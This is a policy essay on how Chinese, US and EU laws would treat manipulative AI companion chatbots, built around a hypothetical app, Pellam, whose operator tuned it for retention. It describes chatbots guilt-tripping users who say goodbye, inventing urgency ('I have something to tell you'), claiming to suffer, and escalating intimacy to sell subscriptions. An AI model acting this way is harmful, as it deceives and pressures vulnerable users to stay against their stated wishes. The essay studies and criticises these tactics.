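Of these laws, Article 19 comes closest to banning the farewell tactics. An authority would not need to prove intent, deception or harm, and it could test compliance by saying goodbye to the chatbot. The article's examples of how a user might ask to leave include voice commands and typed keywords. A chatbot that can hold a conversation should also be able to recognize "I should get some sleep" as a request to leave, so a provider's argument that the phrase is not a keyword would be weak.

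The rules on dependence are harder to use. Article 8(5) describes a character that panders, which fits a flatterer better than one that complains about being left alone. It also requires damage to real relationships, so an authority would face some of the same evidence problems as in Europe. Whether Article 10 applies depends on the provider's goals. Pellam's operator would say it wanted retention, not dependence, and an authority would point to the line in the prompt that makes the character suffer when the user is away.

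An earlier draft also barred false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour, according to Mayer Brown (2026). That provision might have covered a chatbot saying "I have something to tell you" when it has nothing to tell, but the final text omits the ban.

The rules are stricter for minors. Providers may not offer them virtual relatives or partners, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a special mode that limits their time and lets guardians block particular characters or restrict spending. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) connects the rules to a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. The survey doesn't show whether chatbots caused that preference.

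The measures also require providers to get a user's separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from chats, unless another law allows it. A company that wanted to build a reward model from intimate conversations, as Chai did from its own logs, would often need this consent.

Much of the evidence for enforcement would come from the providers. They must file a safety assessment before launching a service, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. The assessment must cover how long people use the service and how the provider handles users in crisis, but it need not measure dependence. Provincial regulators review the assessments and can inspect a company that fails to do one properly.

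China's fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which applies only when a violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm. Other laws may allow heavier penalties. For most companies, the greater threat is an order to suspend the service, which regulators can issue if a provider refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious.

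### Pellam under each law

Pellam isn't sold in China, and Latham & Watkins thinks the measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad. The tables therefore cover a hypothetical case in which Pellam's operator has launched a version in China.

| Law | Whom it protects | Is intent needed? | What would prove a breach | Penalty or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Everyone | No | A missing notice or crisis protocol | Up to $15,000 a day |
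| California SB 243 | Everyone, with extra duties for known minors | No | The same, or missing break reminders for minors | Private suits for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Washington and Oregon, on tactics | Minors | For some tactics | Transcripts and design records | Consumer-law action in Washington, private suits in both |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed) | Minors, and users not shown to be adults | No | Evidence that dependence is likely | AI Act authorities |
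| China | Everyone, with extra duties for minors and older people | Only for rules about goals | Transcripts for exits, wider evidence for dependence | Suspension, and fines of up to 200,000 yuan |

The results for Pellam's settings depend heavily on the user's age.

| Setting | Adult in New York or California | Minor in Washington | Minor under the KIDS Act | Adult in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
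| Warmth | Allowed | Breach if the praise is excessive and designed to create attachment | Possible breach | Probably allowed |
| Urgency | Allowed | Possible breach | Uncertain | Breach if the user has asked to leave |
| Neediness | Allowed | Breach when the user tries to leave | Probable breach | Breach if it obstructs an exit, otherwise uncertain |

Of the laws compared here, only China's measures already restrict how operators tune chatbots for adults. New York and California require notices and crisis protocols for adults, which operators can provide without changing the chatbot's character. In the EU, the off switch in the proposed Digital Fairness Act would help adults who chose to use it, while the AI Act's disclosure rules only require operators to tell them that they are dealing with a machine.

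Britain, like most of the others, is focusing on minors. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality a phrase defining the next year of AI regulation* quotes a government plan to restrict "intimate functionalities" for under-18s on chatbots generally. Limits for minors are easier to defend, partly because they leave adults free to choose and partly because they are less open to the free-speech objections that American companies raise.

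Age is a crude measure of vulnerability. Critics quoted in Euronews' *The EU wants to protect children online. What about everyone else?* (2026) warn that protection based on age alone may leave out disabled people and migrants. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) find this problem even in China's law, which they say classifies vulnerable groups by a single criterion. They propose taking users' mental state into account. That would protect a depressed 40-year-old better, but the operator would have to find out which users were depressed and could then exploit that knowledge.

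### What happened to China's companions

The first visible effect of the Chinese measures was that large companies withdrew their companions. Tencent removed customised characters from its Yuanbao assistant in June 2026. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed in July. These apps had let users create tutors, role-playing characters and romantic partners. Some users had recreated dead relatives, according to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026).

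The measures don't ban companions for adults, so these closures went further than the law required. The companies may have decided that age checks, monitoring for distress and safety filings cost too much for a side feature of a general assistant. ByteDance was moving the business as much as ending it, since Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026).

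Many users were distraught. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. Li cried for days after losing him and never got to say goodbye. Others deleted the apps in protest or urged people to complain to the authorities. Some suspected the government wanted women to have more children, though officials cited mental health and real-life relationships.

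The measures require providers to announce a closure in advance but set no minimum notice period. Doubao gave 12 days' notice. Qwen gave six before it disabled its human-like characters, and its users also lost access to their old conversations. This was abrupt for anyone who was dependent, and a law against dependence could reasonably have required a longer transition and a copy of the chats. The measures give users a right to copy their chat records, but that right is of little use to anyone who learns of it after the records are gone.

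It is too early to say whether the rules have made people better off. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, doubts that they will disrupt companion services much, because companies are working on alternatives. Some users have uploaded their old chats to other apps to try to bring back the same partner, but Li said the alternatives were "just not the same".

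## Arguments for and against a prohibition

The closures in China took away companions that people such as Li Linlin had chosen and wanted to keep. A more precise law would stop only manipulation and leave wanted affection alone, but it would need a workable definition of manipulation. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, which lead to different conclusions about the invented app Pellam.

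### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion openly gives people reasons, and coercion openly removes their acceptable options. Manipulation covertly exploits a weakness in how people make decisions, so they don't understand what is influencing them.

The result for Pellam depends on what has to be hidden. Users can read "don't go yet, I have something to tell you", but they can't see that the operator chose those words, and tuned the other settings, to keep them using the app. If hiding that purpose is enough, urgency and neediness are manipulative, and so is warmth if it works by exploiting a weakness such as loneliness. None of the settings is manipulative if the words themselves have to be hidden. Either way, an operator could stop manipulating people by explaining the settings, even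 if the pleas still worked. That is awkward for this account, because people in the farewell experiments rated such pleas as manipulative, and the same kinds of plea still kept people in the chat.

Other philosophers focus on what happens to the target's reasoning. An influence can bypass reasoning, as a subliminal image might, or corrupt it. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) gives a well-known version of the second idea, in which a manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that don't suit the situation by the manipulator's own standards. On this view, it is manipulation to frighten people with an invented danger but not to warn them about a real one.

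On this account, Pellam's neediness is the clearest case of manipulation. It makes users feel guilty, which makes sense when they have hurt someone, but the operator has no reason to think that anyone is hurt. Urgency corrupts users' reasoning only if the character has nothing to tell them. Warmth is mostly acceptable because enjoying a compliment involves no mistake, but users who believe that the character spent the day thinking about them are mistaken.

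Manipulation can also be pressure that falls short of coercion. Nagging and guilt trips leave people free to refuse but make refusing unpleasant, and they can work even on someone who sees what is happening. Neediness is this kind of pressure, and so is urgency if the chatbot keeps expressing it. Warmth doesn't pressure anyone in a single conversation, though over a year it can make leaving painful, as any friendship can.

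In *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), Michael Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, and that manipulators share a kind of carelessness. They want someone to do something and choose a method that works, without caring whether it shows the person any reason to do it. A salesman who would use true or false figures, whichever sold more, is careless in this sense.

Pellam's operator fits the description closely, because it raised the settings when more people stayed and never asked why they stayed. On Klenk's account, even its warmth is therefore manipulative, though the same warmth would be fine if an operator chose it because users said it improved their conversations. The account also covers clinginess that a model learns from a reward signal, since an operator that rewards whatever keeps users is indifferent to their reasons for staying. The account's weakness is that it is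 too broad, since a supermarket that plays slow music because customers then buy more is just as careless, and few people would want to ban the music.

| Account | Warmth | Urgency | Neediness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Only if it has a hidden purpose and exploits a weakness | Yes, if a hidden purpose is enough | Yes, if a hidden purpose is enough |
| Bypassed or corrupted reasoning | Mostly no | Yes, if there is nothing to tell | Yes |
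| Pressure | No | If repeated | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes, because of how the operator chose it | Yes | Yes |

The accounts mostly agree about neediness but disagree about warmth. This disagreement matters when designing a law, because an authority can judge a message from a transcript but needs the company's records to judge how the company chose it.

Campaigners tend to use looser definitions. In a joint report on companion chatbots, the Paris university law clinic DIGILAW Clinique (SciencesPo) and the European consumer organisation BEUC define manipulation as anything that wholly or partly removes a person's ability to make informed decisions, by changing the options or how the person understands them. They cite Susser and colleagues but drop the requirement that the influence be hidden. Their definition easily covers a false claim of suffering but not ordinary affection.

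Calling something manipulation isn't enough to justify banning it. A friend who guilt-trips you into staying for another drink manipulates you, but few people think that should be illegal. Supporters of a prohibition have to show why manipulation is worse when a company does it.

### The case for a prohibition

A friend who begs you to stay gives up an evening too, while a plea takes Pellam's operator a fraction of a second of computing and can go to every user at once. The operator gains a month's subscription, and the user may lose sleep or money. The operator also has little reason to find out whether users regret staying, because those who stay happily and those who stay out of guilt look the same in its retention figures.

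Users can't see the tuning, either. Each user of Pellam sees only one character and can't tell that it used to be less needy. *Breaking the extractive digital business model*, a position paper for the civil liberties network European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues that fairness can't rely on individual vigilance when services influence people in ways they can't detect or resist (Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, 2026). An operator could reply that users can enjoy a character without knowing how it was tuned. That is a good answer for warmth, but a character's claim to be suffering would probably affect users much less if they knew why the company had written it.

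The users most attached to a companion chatbot are often the most vulnerable to pressure from it. Goutbeek cites research in which some users felt guilty for not giving their companions enough attention, though guilt did not explain the results of the brief experiments on farewells.

The law clinic and BEUC tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI by posing as vulnerable users. Replika's character moved from friendship to a "girlfriend-boyfriend" relationship, although the tester had chosen "friend" mode and hadn't explicitly asked for the change. The app also promoted its paid version more when conversations became emotional or sexual. The tests show that an app can combine growing intimacy with a sales pitch, but they followed only a few invented users and don't show how often this happens.

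The last argument is that people who download a companion app agree to its company, and perhaps to its affection, but not to its trying to stop them from leaving. Similarly, someone who hires a personal trainer agrees to be pushed during the workout, but not to be kept there afterwards. People who use general assistants may not have agreed even to companionship. Goutbeek notes that people who come to treat a chatbot as a friend or therapist often started with practical tasks. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* describes chatbots starting intimate relationships with people who had wanted an assistant.

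The consent argument is the most persuasive of the four because it doesn't require proof of harm. A user who says goodbye has told the operator what they want, and Pellam's operator has set up its product to resist it. In the farewell experiments, enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, though people are sometimes glad they did. The argument supports banning only resistance to goodbyes, since someone enjoying a warm conversation is getting what they agreed to.

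### Objections and replies

**Many people choose warmth and value it**, and the grief of users who lost their companions is hard to dismiss. But choosing an affectionate character doesn't show that someone also wants one that pleads with them to stay when they try to go to bed. Domínguez de Olazábal argues similarly that enjoying any engaging service tells us little about whether we want the company constantly testing how to keep us there longer than we intended.

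In the Commission's consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, so it doesn't measure public opinion. Pellam's operator could get better evidence by letting users turn on warmth, urgency and neediness themselves, because many will turn on neediness if they really like it.

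**Fiction and advertising also appeal to people's emotions.** Novelists make readers cry, and television series end episodes on cliffhangers to bring viewers back. Pellam's urgency looks much like a cliffhanger, but a cliffhanger normally has a next episode behind it, while the character may have nothing to tell. Unlike a chatbot, a novel also can't respond when a reader tries to stop. Advertising is a weak precedent for the operator because the law already restricts some of its emotional appeals, such as claims that a trader's livelihood depends on the sale.

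A law should still leave people free to write a jealous or clingy character and play a scene with it. If a chatbot can't tell whether a goodbye is real or part of the story, it could ask once and accept the answer.

**Companions relieve loneliness.** Goutbeek also cites clinical trials in which therapy chatbots reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. Users report rehearsing difficult conversations, and many say that their companion encourages them to see people. However, a waiting list is a weak comparison, and the trials tested supervised therapy tools, not apps like Pellam. Goutbeek points out that the effect on users depends largely on whether the chatbot replaces time with friends or time alone.

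None of these benefits obviously requires a character to make it hard for users to say goodbye. People in the trials felt less lonely mainly because they felt heard. The best argument for neediness is that being needed comforts people, especially those whose children have left home or whose partner has died. That could be a good reason to let adults choose a character that asks for care, but it doesn't justify imposing one on every user because it improved retention in a test.

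**Adults may judge for themselves.** This is a good reason to let people choose clingy characters, but it doesn't justify what Pellam's operator did, because it changed the settings without telling its users. An adult who says goodnight has decided to leave, and a rule against making it harder to leave protects that decision.

Respecting users' choice also leaves open what the default should be. The Commission considered turning off attention-maximising features for everyone unless they opted in. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that companies could use the option to turn these features off as a defence for designs that are already unlawful. Pellam's operator, for example, could argue that anyone who disliked the pleading was free to turn it off in the settings.

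**A vague ban would make chatbots cold.** Companies that can't tell where the limit is will stay well away from it, as the closures in China suggest. Coldness can also be harmful. In the tests by the law clinic and BEUC, My AI was the most cautious of the three chatbots and usually referred distressed users to outside help, but it sometimes ended the conversation abruptly even when the user was in severe distress.

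This objection is convincing against a general ban on "emotional manipulation" enforced with large fines. It is much weaker against a ban on a short list of specific behaviours, because an operator can remove lines such as "don't go yet" and still let the chatbot use pet names. In the United States, a narrow rule might also be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge, although courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words.

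### Five places to draw the line

BEUC and EDRi both want stronger consumer law. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* argues that current EU law does too little about unfair digital practices, and BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* supports the Commission's proposal because it would introduce clearer rules. The joint report with the law clinic addresses companion chatbots more directly, though its recommendations are a draft for further research. EDRi's paper covers digital services generally, but many of its proposals would apply to a chatbot.

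The table compares five possible rules, including some from these organisations.

| Rule | What an authority must prove | Which Pellam settings it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban listed tactics at exit or payment | What the character wrote, and when | Neediness at exit, and urgency if the list includes it |
| Ban tuning that targets retention | What the operator measured or rewarded | All three |
| Require design against dependence | That dependence was likely and the operator took too little care | Neediness, and possibly warmth |
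| Require operators to keep and disclose tests | That records are missing or incomplete | None directly |
| Limit advertising | That the chatbot offers emotional support and carries advertisements | None |

### Listed tactics at exit or payment

Goutbeek wants the Digital Fairness Act to ban emotionally manipulative retention techniques, such as characters that make users feel guilty when they try to end a conversation. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat would ban guilt framing, urgency cues, and prompts that draw people back when the company infers that they are bored or distressed. They think being open about these tactics can't make them acceptable.

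Goutbeek's version would cover Pellam's neediness at bedtime but probably not its urgency, which works through curiosity rather than guilt. EDRi's version should cover both. Neither clearly covers a character that mentions during a cheerful chat how badly it suffered yesterday, although this may make a user feel more responsible for it.

A list can also be too broad. Goutbeek's example of a guilt-inducing message is "I'll miss you so much if you leave", which some users would take as ordinary affection. A better test would be whether the character accepts the user's goodbye or argues with it. A prohibition should also include a safety exception, because a chatbot ought to keep talking to someone whose goodbye sounds like a suicide note.

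Payment needs a slightly different rule. When the testers saw Replika's subscription offers, the character's replies did not seem to reflect them. A ban on what characters say about money would therefore miss an app that times its offers for intimate moments. EDRi's proposed ban on personalisation that exploits distress, fatigue or addiction would cover this timing, but an authority would have to prove that the app was responding to the user's state.

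### Tuning that targets retention

Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat propose something close to this rule, but not an outright ban. They would require people's explicit consent for "engagement features", meaning those that mainly serve to increase how long, how often or how intensely people use a service, rather than to provide the core service. They would also presume that A/B testing to increase engagement or spending is unfair unless the company shows that it is necessary, proportionate and compatible with people's rights. The law clinic and BEUC want a ban on features that are addictive by design.

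The distinction between the core service and engagement features works quite well for Pellam. Affection is much of what a companion app sells, so warmth could stay on. Urgency and neediness do little except keep people in the app, so they would be off unless a user turned them on.

A total ban on tuning for retention would be worse than presuming that engagement tests are unfair, because a presumption still lets the operator defend a test, for example by showing that the extra users who stayed were glad they did. A ban would cover warmth that users love, and it would cover a mental-health chatbot such as Ash, whose users need to return to benefit. It would also be easy to evade, since an operator could train on thumbs-up ratings or agreement and get much of the same effect, as Slingshot's simulations suggest.

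### A duty to design against dependence

Goutbeek compares chatbots in positions of emotional trust to therapists, who have professional duties to vulnerable people. Under the proposed duty of care, providers would have to use clinical expertise in design, monitor outcomes and direct people to professional help when appropriate. The duty would depend on how people use a product, not how the company markets it, so a company could not avoid it by calling a companion "entertainment". Providers that did not want the duty would have to discourage health-related use.

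The law clinic and BEUC would change the AI Act so that psychological harm such as dependence counts even without physical injury, and would set stricter requirements for more immersive companions. They also suggest shifting the burden of proof in online manipulation cases. EDRi similarly wants companies to have to prove that their designs are fair.

Of the five rules, only this one could cover a companion that makes people dependent without pleading. It probably wouldn't cover Pellam's urgency, because a delay of a minute or so is unlikely to make anyone dependent. It could also wrongly prohibit an app whose users rely on it heavily but are better off for it. For example, a housebound person who talks to a companion every day may find it hard to give up, as they would a telephone.

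If the burden of proof shifted to operators, Pellam's operator would struggle to defend itself because it has no wellbeing data. Small companies would also find it hard to prove that a warm character is harmless, since even large trials haven't settled the matter. Some would make their characters colder to be safe. It would be fairer to shift the burden only after an authority had shown that the operator tuned the character for engagement.

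Goutbeek also proposes requiring providers to have a plan for ending the service and to let people take their data elsewhere, which would help when a company withdraws a companion. These requirements would not address Pellam's pleas, but they would reduce the operator's power over people who are already attached.

### Keeping and disclosing tests

EDRi would require companies to keep logs of their design choices and experiments, assess how their designs affect behaviour, and give regulators access to the results. Users would get a dashboard showing how much time they spend on a service, what nudges they receive and how the company personalises them. The law clinic and BEUC want mandatory audits of algorithms.

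An authority enforcing such a rule would only have to show that the records were missing or incomplete. The rule would not stop Pellam's operator from using any of its settings, but it would preserve evidence for a case under another law. If the duty covered only existing tests, an operator could avoid it by testing nothing. EDRi's impact assessments would help, since a company would have to study the likely effects whether or not it had run an experiment.

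Goutbeek would add independent ratings, modelled on the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which has crash-tested cars and published star ratings since 1997. Euro NCAP cannot ban cars, but when the Rover 100 got one star, sales collapsed and the manufacturer withdrew the model. Goutbeek cites research in which the proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars.

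Testers could rate companions on how they respond to goodbyes, crises and pressure for agreement. The comparison with cars is limited because a buyer has no feelings for a car before seeing its rating, while someone who loves a character may stay despite a poor score. Ratings would be more useful to new users and parents. Testers would also need to hold long conversations in several languages, since Goutbeek warns that a chatbot might plead only with some users or in some languages.

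### Limits on advertising

Goutbeek would restrict advertising on chatbots that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. A provider would have to choose between carrying advertisements and offering simulated empathy. Goutbeek argues that a subscription aligns the company's interests with the user's, because every message uses computing power and the most profitable subscriber is one who gets a lot of value from little use, whereas advertising rewards the company for increasing use.

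Pellam shows the weakness of this argument. It has no advertisements, so the rule would not apply to it, yet its operator still made the character needier. Subscriptions may give operators less reason to encourage endless chatting, but they still reward attachment, because an operator's ideal customer says little and feels too guilty to cancel.

The rule could also prohibit too much. A general assistant with advertisements might have to stop responding sympathetically to someone who mentions a bereavement. People who can't afford a subscription could also lose free access. Goutbeek replies that tools with real medical benefits should be provided through the health system, and that losing free access to tools that don't work is no special injustice. This reply leaves out the value of company, which can matter to someone without being a medical treatment.

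Goutbeek's fallback, a ban on paid influence inside the chatbot's answers, is narrower and easier to defend. No major provider was doing this in April 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had spoken against it, so a ban would disrupt little existing business. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would restrict some personalised advertising, including ads based on profiling with sensitive data such as health information. But the Commission left out a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's own impact assessment had included that ban.
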